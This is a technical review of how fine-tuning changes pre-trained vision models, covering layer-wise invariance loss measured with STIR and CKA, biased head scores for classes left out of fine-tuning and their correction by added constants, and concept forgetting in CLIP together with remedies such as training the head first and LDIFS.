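| Pre-trained on ImageNet | 97% | 86% |
| Pre-trained on the other CIFAR dataset | 99% | 91% |
| Random | 98% | 92% |

ImageNet pre-training did not improve accuracy. This is surprising, since vision transformers usually need a lot of pre-training, and it suggests that something about the setup was unusual. The ImageNet network classified only 51% of images correctly on its own pre-training task. Because pre-training didn't improve accuracy, these experiments can't show that keeping pre-trained invariances makes a classifier better.

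### Which layers keep their invariances

In the networks fine-tuned for classification, forgetting and learning were moderate in the first layers, fell until layer 5, then rose to slightly above their starting level. During fine-tuning, forgetting stayed below 0.6 in every layer on CIFAR-10 and below 0.45 on CIFAR-100.

Measured by CKA, however, the first layers hardly changed. Merlin and colleagues suggest that these layers had to adapt to a new kind of image. Another possible cause is the patch size. A 32-pixel colour patch contains 3,072 numbers, which the standard 12-layer model compresses into 768, so its first step discards many possible differences between patches. Fine-tuning could change which differences are discarded without much effect on ordinary photographs, and only STIR would detect the change. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

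The network trained from scratch scored higher on both forgetting and learning than the fine-tuned networks in every layer, and the gap was large in layers 1 to 6. Merlin and colleagues conclude that pre-training gives the early layers reusable invariances. However, the baseline scores come from comparing a trained network with its own random starting weights, which contained nothing worth keeping. The result shows that pre-trained layers change less than random ones.

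A better baseline for the fine-tuned network would be one that learned the same task separately. Nanda and colleagues made a similar comparison with convolutional ResNet-18s. Even when two networks started from different random weights, or one was trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, they shared more invariances in early layers than in late ones. Early layers can therefore share invariances even when neither network was trained from the other.

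ImageNet pre-training also led to less forgetting in layers 7 to 12 than CIFAR pre-training, although the ranking was reversed under CKA. Merlin and colleagues infer that ImageNet gives the later layers more useful invariances. But the ImageNet networks were the least accurate on both CIFAR datasets, so it is unclear whether the surviving invariances were useful.

Fine-tuning for reconstruction changed the network more than fine-tuning for classification did. Learning was higher in every layer, and forgetting began to rise at layer 3 instead of layer 5. We would expect this, because rebuilding an image requires details that a classifier can ignore.

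Forgetting in the later layers peaked in the first few passes through the data and then partly reversed. The network tended to classify corrupted CIFAR-10 images better when forgetting varied more between layers, with a correlation of 0.78. This was the strongest correlation among the 352 combinations that Merlin and colleagues tried. It passed a correction for multiple tests, but the data points were successive stages of a single training run. The pattern held for other runs with the same optimiser (the rule for updating weights) but not with Adam, a popular alternative.

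### Do deep invariances move?

An invariance that seems to disappear from one layer might still exist in another. To look for this, Merlin and colleagues defined the flow from pre-trained layer *i* to fine-tuned layer *j*:

$$\text{flow}(i\to j)=\mathrm{STIR}(\text{fine-tuned}_j\mid\text{pre-trained}_i)-\mathrm{STIR}(\text{fine-tuned}_i\mid\text{pre-trained}_i)$$

A positive value means that layer *j* of the fine-tuned network shares the invariances of the pre-trained layer *i* better than the fine-tuned layer *i* does. The table gives some values for the ImageNet network after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

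| Pre-trained layer | Fine-tuned layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| 6 | −0.17 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| 9 | −0.39 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 12 | −0.28 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |

Merlin and colleagues conclude that layers 6 to 12 of the pre-trained network correspond most closely to layers 4 to 8 of the fine-tuned one. They call this compression and suggest that it frees the later layers to learn the new task. In the reconstruction network, the invariances of layers 1 and 2 also appeared to spread to layers 2 to 6.

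The effect is small. The largest value for CIFAR-10 classification is 0.06, and repeated STIR measurements in Nanda and colleagues' experiments typically varied by 0.01 or 0.02. The direction is consistent on CIFAR-10, where none of the 18 values linking pre-trained layers 7–12 to fine-tuned layers 4–6 is negative. On CIFAR-100, only 10 of those 18 values are positive and none exceeds 0.04.

A positive flow can also arise when no invariances move between layers. Suppose that before fine-tuning, layer 5 already shares layer 9's invariances with a score of 0.75. Fine-tuning leaves layer 5 unchanged but changes layer 9 so much that its score against its pre-trained version falls to 0.70. The flow from layer 9 to layer 5 is then +0.05, close to the values in the table. Merlin and colleagues could have ruled this out by reporting how much the pre-trained network's layers share invariances with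 one another, but they did not.

If layer 5 represents two images identically, layers 6 to 12 must too. Fine-tuning could therefore at most make an exact invariance appear in an earlier layer, not move it there from later layers. When a later layer scores lower on invariance than an earlier one, the earlier layer's representations must match only approximately, and later layers enlarge the remaining differences.

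A similar finding about language models has the same ambiguity. Durrani and colleagues describe linguistic information as becoming "localized to the lower layers" after fine-tuning, but they could get that result if only the upper layers lost information.

### What STIR adds to CKA, and how far to trust it

Unlike plain CKA, STIR creates new images, so it can reveal differences that the dataset's images would not. Nanda and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. The CKA between their last layers before the head was 0.967, but the STIR scores were 0.61 and 0.56. When they trained both networks to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images, CKA was 0.937 and both STIR scores were about 0.94. The networks' predictions were consistent with the STIR scores. The ordinary pair agreed on only 35% to 52% of the matched images,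 while the pair trained to resist misleading changes agreed on about 90%.

Those scores also give a rough scale for forgetting. Two ordinary networks that had never shared weights would have a forgetting score of about 0.4 in their last layers. If the same holds for vision transformers, a late layer with that score would resemble its pre-trained version no more than the same layer of a separately trained network would.

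The main weakness of STIR is that a layer may represent an enormous number of images identically, and the score depends on which of them the procedure finds. When Nanda and colleagues searched for matched images that the second network would represent as differently as possible, the scores fell below 0.1 for every pair of networks, including the pair that had scored 0.94. The usual method therefore estimates how far the networks agree on typical matches, although they nearly always disagree strongly on some others.

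The results also depend on how the search is done. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, found that the random starting image made little difference, but that adding a preference for natural-looking or unnatural-looking results changed their conclusions about a network's invariances. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared gradient descent with a gradient-free search. For the late layers of ordinary networks, the gradient-free search found images that differed more from the originals, yet other networks recognised them far more easily.

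Matched images for deep layers seldom look like photographs. Many of those in Feather and colleagues' experiments looked like noise, and people could rarely identify the objects in them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching several networks at once makes the images more recognisable, but less so for transformers. A network could therefore lose its invariance to noise-like patterns and still ignore changes in lighting or pose just as well. Feather and colleagues checked that every match was far closer than chance and that the network gave it the same class as the original image. Merlin and colleagues report no such checks on their 50-step matches.

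CKA can also miss a difference because it subtracts the average representation from each set. If the fine-tuned layer shifted every noise-like image in the same direction, it would clearly distinguish those images from photographs but could still have a CKA score of 1.

### Other studies of vision transformers

Like Merlin and colleagues, several other researchers found that the late layers change most. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) matched neurons in three vision transformers with words describing the images that activated them most. Fine-tuning on bird species or blood cells reduced the number of different concepts in the late layers. The shift was larger for blood cells, which look nothing like the pre-training images. Xia found that the late blocks in CLIP largely determine whether fine-tuning spreads attention out or concentrates it.

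The pattern most similar to Merlin and colleagues' result for invariances comes from astronomy. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) describes a vision transformer trained on simulated images to find gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. After its developers retrained every layer on real telescope images, it found fewer lenses. Blocks 1 and 2 changed substantially, blocks 3 to 9 stayed fairly stable, and blocks 10 to 12 changed most. Unlike in Merlin and colleagues' study, CKA was enough to detect the change in the first blocks.

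The developers then froze blocks 1 to 8, mixed in the real images gradually and changed the training objective. The new version ranked all 110 known lenses in its test set among its top 500 candidates, compared with 88 for the version trained only on simulations. Since they made several changes at once, we can't tell how much the freezing contributed.

There is less support for movement towards shallower layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet transformer on blurred or noisy photographs. When the final head was applied to the class token at every layer, the correct class ranked first at an earlier layer than before fine-tuning, especially for blurred images. This fits the idea that fine-tuning makes some computations happen in earlier layers, but it concerns the network's answers, not its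 old invariances. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on blurred images from 65% to as much as 75%, but it hardly changed how similar the network's internal features were for a photograph and its blurred copy.

Pre-training can also determine which way information moves between layers during fine-tuning. In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) studied a masked autoencoder, a vision transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Before fine-tuning, its information about classes was spread over many layers. A linear probe on the last layer classified 67.7% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 70.1% for a probe on all layers together. Fine-tuning gathered this information into the last layer. Merlin and colleagues describe movement in the opposite direction, but they used only networks pre-trained to classify images, in which the last layer already has to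 contain the class information.

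## ImageNet classes left out of fine-tuning: lost accuracy, intact features

Fine-tuning a classifier on only some of its classes can make it fail on the missing classes, even though its backbone has become better at telling them apart. Most of the damage is in the head, which scores the missing classes too low, and adding the same number to all of their scores recovers much of the lost accuracy. The evidence is good when the test images are in the same style as the fine-tuning images, and weaker when the images change over time. The experiments did not test whether the network still recognises the photographs it was pre-trained on.

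### What happens to the missing classes

Suppose an engineer wants a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object in photographs to work on sketches, but has sketches of only 500 kinds. She keeps the pre-trained head, which already covers all 1,000 classes, and fine-tunes every weight on the 500, hoping that accuracy on the other 500 will also improve. *Holistic Transfer* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that it usually collapses, and called this catastrophic forgetting. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) examined the cause and reached a different conclusion. The papers share many authors, so this is largely one group revising its own explanation.

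Mai and colleagues used three benchmarks:

- **ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S** contain paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and sketches of all 1,000. The network was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuning covered a random half of the classes.
- **Office-Home** has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, such as clip art and product pictures. A ResNet-50 learned all 65 classes in one style, then fine-tuning covered 30 of them in another.
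- **VTAB** is a collection of varied datasets, of which they used eight, including pets, flowers and satellite images. The network was CLIP's vision transformer, with a head built from CLIP's representations of the class names. Fine-tuning covered half of each dataset's classes.

The table shows average accuracy in the new style. The network always had to choose among all the classes.

| Benchmark | Network | Fine-tuned classes | Absent classes | All classes |
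|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R and -S | Pre-trained | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| | Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 3.5% | 43.3% |
| Office-Home | Pre-trained | 61.8% | 65.5% | 63.8% |
| | Fine-tuned | 88.3% | 22.4% | 53.5% |
| VTAB | Pre-trained | 59.3% | 57.4% | 58.3% |
| | Fine-tuned | 86.4% | 39.1% | 62.8% |

On Office-Home, fine-tuning made the classifier worse overall.

### The backbone still separates the absent classes

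To test the backbone without the head, Mai and colleagues used nearest-class-mean classification. They set aside some labelled images of every class in the new style, including the absent classes, and averaged the representations of each class to get a mean μ. They then assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\min_{c}\left\lVert \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}-\mu_c\right\rVert$$

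Here *h*(*x*) is the image's representation. Like a linear probe, this method replaces the head, but it has no weights to train.

On ImageNet-R and -S, nearest-mean accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% before fine-tuning to 50.5% after it. On Office-Home it rose from 73.7% to 75.8%. The VTAB average also rose, by about 3 points, but accuracy fell on three of its eight datasets and on two of the six Office-Home style pairs. Most of these drops were about a point or less. The exception was the flower dataset, which had only 510 training images. Accuracy there fell by 3.6 points on the absent classes and 10.3 on the fine-tuned classes, so fine-tuning had probably made the backbone worse.

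The network could improve on this test even if it lost some of its pre-trained knowledge about the absent classes. Fine-tuning on sketches makes the backbone better at processing sketches in general, which helps with all 1,000 classes and could more than offset the loss.

Mai and colleagues suggest why the improvement spreads to absent classes. In a simple two-layer linear network, a training step moves the representation of any image *x* by a sum over the training images, each weighted by its similarity to *x*. The representations of an absent class therefore move much like those of the fine-tuned classes it resembles. If the change of style affects similar classes similarly, the correction for one also helps the other. They confirmed this in a toy network with four clusters of points, but it remains a preliminary explanation for a ResNet-50.

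### The head's scores are biased

The head's output for an absent class can be split into two factors. With *S* as the fine-tuned classes and *U* as the absent ones, the probability of an absent class *c* is

$$p(c\mid x)=p(U\mid x)\times p(c\mid x,\,U)$$

The left-hand factor is the probability that the image belongs to any absent class, and the right-hand factor is the probability of *c* given that it does. To measure the right-hand factor alone, Mai and colleagues restricted the network's predictions to the absent classes. Under this restriction, ResNet-50's accuracy on the absent ImageNet-S classes rose from 29.6% before fine-tuning to 55.2% after it. With all 1,000 classes available, it fell from 23.4% to 5.3%. So the original head still separates the absent classes from one another, but it almost always scores a fine-tuned class above all of them.

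The arithmetic of training shows why. When the network trains on an image whose label is some other class, one step of gradient descent changes the head's row of weights for class *c* by

$$\Delta w_c=-\eta\,p_c(x)\,h(x)$$

where η is the learning rate and *p* is the probability that the network gave to *c*. No fine-tuning image has an absent class as its label, so every step pushes all the absent rows away from the same representations. If the rows all move by about the same vector, all the absent scores for a given test image fall by about the same amount and their order doesn't change. Mai and colleagues found that the absent rows had indeed moved in very similar directions, while the rows for fine-tuned classes had moved apart. They also used CKA to compare the relations among the rows before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-R and -S. The score was 0.999 for absent classes and 0.969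 for fine-tuned ones.

The rows for fine-tuned classes also grow longer, which raises those classes' scores. But this is only part of the problem, since when Mai and colleagues rescaled all rows to equal length, absent-class accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 3.8% on ImageNet-R and -S, and from 22.4% to 29.8% on Office-Home.

A similar pattern appears in research on making networks forget chosen classes. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a ResNet-18 that continued training on CIFAR-10 without three of the ten classes. Its head's biases for those classes, which are constants added to their scores, became much smaller than the others. The same happened in a network trained from scratch without the three classes, so a low bias doesn't show whether the backbone has learned a class or never seen it.

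### Adding one constant: an example

A hypothetical classifier sorts drawings into chairs, lamps and clocks. It was fine-tuned only on chairs, so lamp and clock are the absent classes. The table gives the head's scores for three drawings and the result of adding 3 to the scores of both absent classes.

| Drawing | Chair | Lamp | Clock | Answer | Answer after adding 3 to lamp and clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
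| Lamp, before fine-tuning | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Lamp | – |
| The same lamp, after fine-tuning | 4.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Chair | Lamp (4.5 against 4.0) |
| Ordinary chair, after fine-tuning | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | Chair | Chair (5.0 against 4.2) |
| Odd-looking chair, after fine-tuning | 3.2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | Chair | Lamp (4.0 against 3.2) |

For the lamp drawing, the combined probability of the two absent classes, lamp and clock, falls from 76% to 9%. But lamp still scores 2 points higher than clock, so it holds 88% of their combined probability, as before. Adding any constant above 2.5 to both classes' scores restores the right answer.

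Any constant above 2.2 misclassifies the odd-looking chair as a lamp, so no single constant gets all three drawings right. The same trade-off occurs in real networks. With the best possible constant, absent-class accuracy on ImageNet-R and -S rises from 3.5% to 47.6%, while accuracy on the fine-tuned classes falls from 81.3% to 73.6%.

Some of that 81.3% came from ignoring half of the possible answers, which makes the task easier. A network fine-tuned on all the classes scored only 72.4% on the same ones. Tu and colleagues had seen a more extreme case with photographs from wildlife cameras. When every species was a possible answer, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the fine-tuned species from 35.7% to 51.1%. When they removed the species absent from fine-tuning from the list of possible answers, the pre-trained network did better, scoring 58.4% against 52.7% for the fine-tuned one.

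### Choosing the constant without absent-class images

Finding the best constant requires labelled images of the absent classes, but anyone who had them would use them for fine-tuning. Mai and colleagues tried two ways to estimate the constant from the fine-tuning data alone.

For each fine-tuning image, the score-gap method subtracts the average score of the absent classes from the average score of the wrong fine-tuned classes. The constant is the mean of this gap over all the images. The reasoning is that the pre-trained network scores wrong classes similarly in both groups, so any gap after fine-tuning is a sign of bias.

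The rehearsal method splits the fine-tuning classes into two sets and fine-tunes a copy of the pre-trained network on one set, while the other stands in for the absent classes. The researcher finds the constant that balances accuracy on the two sets, repeats this with three different splits and applies the result to the actual fine-tuned network.

The table compares both with the best constant, which Mai and colleagues found using the test images, and with Tu and colleagues' training-time method. Each cell gives accuracy on all classes, then on absent classes.

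| Method | ImageNet-R and -S | Office-Home | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues' method | 47.5% / 23.1% | 72.0% / 66.6% | 63.8% / 43.5% |
| Constant from score gap | 55.9% / 30.5% | 65.0% / 44.9% | 66.8% / 48.2% |
| Constant from rehearsal | 57.1% / 54.0% | 72.2% / 63.1% | 57.4% / 67.8% |
| Best constant | 60.8% / 47.6% | 72.7% / 66.9% | 69.3% / 62.8% |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 71.1% / 69.8% | 82.1% / 82.9% | 80.6% / 81.3% |

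Neither method was reliable on every benchmark. Rehearsal nearly matched the best constant on Office-Home, but on VTAB it overshot so far that overall accuracy fell below that of the uncorrected network, possibly because some VTAB datasets have few classes. The satellite dataset has only five for fine-tuning, which leaves two or three for the rehearsal. The score-gap method never reduced overall accuracy below that of plain fine-tuning, but on Office-Home and VTAB it recovered only about half of the lost absent-class accuracy.

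Even with the best constant, the network scores about 10 points lower than one fine-tuned on all the classes. That gap comes from what the network didn't learn without images of the absent classes, rather than from what it lost.

### Was it forgetting?

Tu and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse during training. Their main method makes ten copies of the network, trains each on the fine-tuning classes minus a random three, and averages the changes. Each copy becomes biased against different missing classes, so averaging should partly cancel the bias while keeping the adjustment to the new style, which all ten share. They also froze the head, penalised changes in the scores of absent classes relative to one another, and added a penalty to stop the representations collapsing into a few directions. Freezing the head alone raised absent-class accuracy on Office-Home from 22.4% to 43.4%. Combining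 all the methods raised it to 66.5%, slightly above the pre-trained network's 65.7%.

Mai and colleagues found that freezing the head harms the backbone. On Office-Home, nearest-mean accuracy on the absent classes was 73.7% before fine-tuning, 75.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 69.5% after fine-tuning with a frozen head. They argue that training always pushes the absent classes' scores down, so if the head can't change, the backbone has to. Freezing the head is therefore reasonable for someone who will use the network as it is, but a poor choice for someone who can correct the scores afterwards.

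The collapse in accuracy is catastrophic forgetting by the usual definition, which concerns abilities. Mai and colleagues show that, for most of these datasets, the network kept the information it needs. They did not test whether it lost information that no class in the dataset needs. Tu and colleagues found that representations on Office-Home collapsed towards fewer dimensions, which is compatible with good nearest-mean accuracy but could well mean that other information was lost.

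This failure can be dangerous in practice. Tu and colleagues paired six harmless fungi with similar-looking toxic ones and fine-tuned CLIP on only the harmless ones. The share of toxic fungi that it labelled harmless rose from 46.7% to 96.7%. Their method reduced this only to 83.3%.

### Dissimilar classes and changing images

A random half of ImageNet is an easy test because it contains close relatives of nearly everything in the other half. Mai and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned on sketches of related classes only, such as 118 kinds of dog or 398 kinds of animal, which left objects like televisions and lorries absent. They plotted accuracy on fine-tuned classes against accuracy on absent ones as they varied the constant, and measured the area under the curve so that the result would not depend on a single value. Fine-tuning still improved on the pre-trained network, but by less than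 with a random half. The improvement was also smaller with very few fine-tuning classes, especially on Office-Home.

The result also depended on the optimiser. It held across a wide range of learning rates with plain stochastic gradient descent, but only at small enough learning rates with Adam and similar methods, which engineers often use for fine-tuning.

In all these tests, the absent classes appeared in the same style as the fine-tuning images. The wildlife cameras are a harder test because the training photographs come from an earlier period than the test photographs, and both the animals and the scenery change. Fine-tuning on them cut absent-class accuracy from 25.9% to 0.6%. Nearest-mean accuracy barely moved, from 32.0% to 31.8%, so the backbone was about as good as before. But when the network could choose only among absent species, its accuracy fell from 33.9% to 27.3%. Adding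 a constant to the scores of all absent species can't fix this, because the head had become worse at telling them apart.

Remedies applied during training did better on these cameras. When Tu and colleagues combined their averaging method with the penalty on absent-class scores, absent-class accuracy fell only slightly, from 26.4% before fine-tuning to 25.2%, and overall accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.5%.

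In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), whose team also overlaps with Mai's, returned to the problem with BioCLIP 2, a model pre-trained on images of living things. They adapted the model to each camera using LoRA and a training objective that compensates for rare species, then tested it on the next period's photographs. Across 50 cameras, adding a constant to the scores of rare and absent species raised average accuracy from 79.8% to 83.7%, about half of the way to the 87.0% scored by a model trained on photographs from all periods. However, they chose the constant that worked best on the test photographs, and describe choosing it without future data as an open challenge.

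### The same repair on language models

A language model is also a kind of classifier, since it scores every token (a word or part of a word) as a candidate for the next one. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026) tested whether fixed changes to these scores could undo the damage further training does to a model's predictions of ordinary web text. The paper covered 14 pairs of models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each model, Yang fitted a constant for each of the 4,096 most common tokens. Because such a correction can improve any model, Yang also fitted one to the original model and subtracted its gain.

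The constants recovered less than 10% of the loss in every pair. Also dividing all the scores by a single fitted number raised the best result to 36%. Models trained further on mathematics had lost the most and recovered only about 1% of that loss. This is probably because mathematics and web text share most of their common tokens, so there is no separate group of absent classes whose scores all fall together.

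Yang also damaged a small simulated model by adding random noise to its output weights, without shifting the scores overall. The combined correction still recovered 29% of the loss, so partial recovery is weak evidence that biased scores caused the damage. The evidence is stronger for image classifiers because Mai and colleagues also tested the backbone and the order of the absent classes' scores separately.

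## CLIP: how much zero-shot recognition is lost, and what sets the amount

CLIP can recognise thousands of kinds of object from their names alone. Fine-tuning it on one narrow task can leave this ability nearly intact or destroy almost all of it, depending on the learning rate, the fine-tuning method and the task. The measured loss is usually much smaller with linear probes than with CLIP's own text-based classifier, because part of the damage is a mismatch between the new image representations and the old text representations. But the probes often show a real loss too, whereas in most of Mai and colleagues' experiments the features for left-out classes stayed intact.

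### How CLIP classifies without examples

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that turn pictures and phrases into vectors of the same length. OpenAI pre-trained the encoders together on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. In each batch, training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowers the image's similarity to the other texts.

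To sort photographs into classes, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a lamp" for each class. The predicted class is the one whose phrase is most similar to the image:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{c}\ \psi(c)^{\top}\phi(x)$$

Here φ(*x*) is the image's vector and ψ(*c*) is the vector for the phrase about class *c*, both scaled to length 1. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to the lamp phrase, 0.22 to the chair phrase and 0.19 to the clock phrase, CLIP classifies it as a lamp. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP gets no labelled examples of the classes. The best of the original CLIP models is about as accurate on ImageNet as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labels.

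The text vectors act as a classification head with one row per class, so measuring zero-shot accuracy is a form of reattaching the old head. Fine-tuning usually changes only the image encoder, not the text vectors. If the image representations rotate, as in the earlier example with four inputs, zero-shot accuracy can collapse even though no information has been lost.

### Concept forgetting

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, used the term "concept forgetting" for a fine-tuned model's loss of ability to recognise things outside its downstream task. Nobody can test CLIP on everything it learned from 400 million pairs, so they sampled its knowledge with ordinary labelled datasets. To avoid the mismatch problem, they measured the change in the accuracy of a linear probe:

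$$\Delta_{LP}(D)=A_{LP}(f_{\text{fine-tuned}},D)-A_{LP}(f_{\text{pre-trained}},D)$$

*D* is a dataset that fine-tuning did not use, *f* is the image encoder, and *A* is the accuracy of a probe trained on *D*'s labelled images. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive value means fine-tuning on the downstream task made *D* easier to classify.

In the first version of the paper, Mukhoti and colleagues also reported the change in zero-shot accuracy, so we can compare the two tests on the same networks. The table shows some results for a CLIP vision transformer after ordinary fine-tuning on satellite images (EuroSAT), traffic signs (GTSRB) or house numbers (SVHN). CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of everyday things, and RESISC45 has 45 kinds of scene photographed from above.

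| Downstream task | Tested on | Change in zero-shot accuracy (points) | Change in probe accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | CIFAR-100 | −24.6 | −9.8 |
| Satellite images | RESISC45 | −28.4 | −2.2 |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-100 | −42.6 | −19.8 |
| Traffic signs | RESISC45 | −35.9 | −8.7 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | −46.2 | −24.1 |
| House numbers | RESISC45 | −37.2 | −10.0 |

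After fine-tuning on satellite images, nearly all of the zero-shot loss on RESISC45 came from mismatch, since a new probe recovered the classes almost as well as before. On CIFAR-100, probe accuracy fell by 40% to 52% as many points as zero-shot accuracy, so the image encoder had become worse at separating the classes. This may understate the damage, because a probe trained on CIFAR-100's 50,000 labelled images could relearn distinctions that the encoder now represents badly. The comparison also lacks a network with random weights, which would show how well a probe does without pre-training.

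Some changes were gains. Fine-tuning on traffic signs raised probe accuracy on house numbers by 16.8 points, presumably because speed-limit signs contain digits.

### Ten downstream tasks

The later version of the study covers ten downstream tasks and compares six existing ways to fine-tune. Ordinary fine-tuning starts with the text vectors as the head, then updates the head and the image encoder together. A second method trains the head alone before updating it together with the image encoder. Two more add a penalty for moving the encoder's weights from their original values, one starting with the text vectors as the head and the other with a trained head. The last two also update the text encoder, one with CLIP's original matching objective and one with an ordinary classification objective.

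The table gives the average change in probe accuracy on the other datasets, in percentage points. The last column shows results for LDIFS, the remedy Mukhoti and colleagues proposed.

| Downstream task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Head trained first | Head first, weight penalty | Head first, LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.96 | −0.11 | +1.03 | +0.86 |
| ImageNet | −1.26 | −0.87 | −0.10 | +0.35 |
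| Stanford Cars | −1.56 | −0.63 | +0.47 | −0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.60 | −0.81 | +1.16 | +1.18 |
| Textures (DTD) | −3.01 | −1.76 | +0.01 | +0.53 |
| Scenes from above (RESISC45) | −3.79 | −2.27 | +0.66 | +0.90 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | −5.72 | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | −5.90 | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | −8.76 | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | −11.12 | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |

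Ordinary fine-tuning caused some loss of recognition whichever task it used, but the average loss varied more than tenfold between tasks. It was smallest for tasks with varied photographs of everyday things and largest for digits. This is probably because a digit classifier can ignore colour, texture and nearly everything else that CLIP learned to represent, though no one tested this directly. The loss also differed widely between test datasets. After fine-tuning on house numbers, probes for CIFAR-100 lost 24 points while those for handwritten digits lost nothing.

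Fine-tuning both encoders with CLIP's own matching objective did not protect against forgetting, and it caused the most of any method on seven of the ten tasks.

Other pre-trained models also forget when fine-tuned. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned some on ImageNet and averaged the change in probe accuracy over five datasets. DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained without labels on 142 million images, lost 2.7 points in its base size and 1.9 in its large size. CLIP models of similar sizes lost 2.9 and 2.3. Masked autoencoders, pre-trained on only 1.3 million images, lost 5.1 and 4.3. In all three families, the larger model lost less. Models pre-trained on more data also mostly lost less, but their training objectives differed too, so the experiment can't separate the effects of dataset size and objective.

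### What an untrained head does to good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) proposes a mechanism for part of this damage. When fine-tuning starts, a new head is untrained, so its errors are large. Training passes those errors back through the head to the backbone, which changes to suit a head that is still changing.

The error signal that reaches the representation of one image is

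$$g=\sum_{c}(p_c-y_c)\,w_c$$

where *p* is the predicted probability of class *c*, *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *w* is the head's row of weights for the class. With 200 classes and an untrained head, every probability is about 0.005. The error for the correct class is therefore −0.995, almost as large as it can be, and it pushes the representation in whatever direction that class's random row happens to point. Once the head has learned the task, most errors are small and the rows point in useful directions.

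The distortion does most harm to images that look unlike the training data. Suppose a backbone computes *h* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ with both weights equal to 1, the head multiplies *h* by a single weight, and the right answer is *x*₁ + *x*₂. The features are already perfect, so the head's weight only needs to be 1. But it starts at 0, and every training input is (1, 0), for which the right answer is 1. If we train the backbone and head together in small steps, *b*₁ rises to about 1.27 and the head's weight to about 0.79. Their product is 1, so the network gets the training inputs right. But *b*₂ stays at 1 because *x*₂ is 0 in every training input, so for the input (0, 1) the network outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

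If we train the head first, it reaches 1 while the backbone stays unchanged. The error is then zero, so further training changes nothing, and the model gives the right answer for both inputs.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten datasets that contained the downstream classes but differed from the training images, for instance in style. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for a linear probe on the frozen backbone and 68.9% for training the head first and then the whole model. Ordinary fine-tuning did better than the probe only on the two datasets very similar to the training images, as the theory predicts.

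According to *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), fine-tuning a CLIP transformer on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 80.7% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 58.4% to 52.8%. The largest drop on any of these sets was from 50.1% to 35.2%. Training the head first gave 49.1% on that set and 81.7% on ImageNet.

These tests measure whether a network still recognises the downstream classes in unfamiliar images, which is easier than recognising unrelated things. For unrelated things, an untrained head accounts for only some of the loss. Training the head first reduced forgetting on all ten of Mukhoti and colleagues' tasks and cut the average loss from 4.4 points to 2.6, but their ordinary method already started from CLIP's text vectors, which are far from random. The method that used CLIP's matching objective had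 no new head and caused more forgetting than either.

### Holding the representations in place

LDIFS, the remedy in the last column of the table, penalises changes in the network's internal representations during fine-tuning:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert \Phi_{\text{now}}(x_i)-\Phi_{\text{pre-trained}}(x_i)\big\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Φ joins an image's representations from several layers into one vector. Mukhoti and colleagues found that keeping only the last layer's representation stable did little to prevent forgetting.

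LDIFS came from asking why the older weight penalty worked. Two sets of weights can be far apart and still compute nearly the same thing, so distance between weights is an indirect measure of what a network has lost. LDIFS let the weights drift further than the weight penalty did, but it kept the representations closer to the originals. With the head trained first, its accuracy on the new task was within two points of ordinary fine-tuning on all ten tasks.

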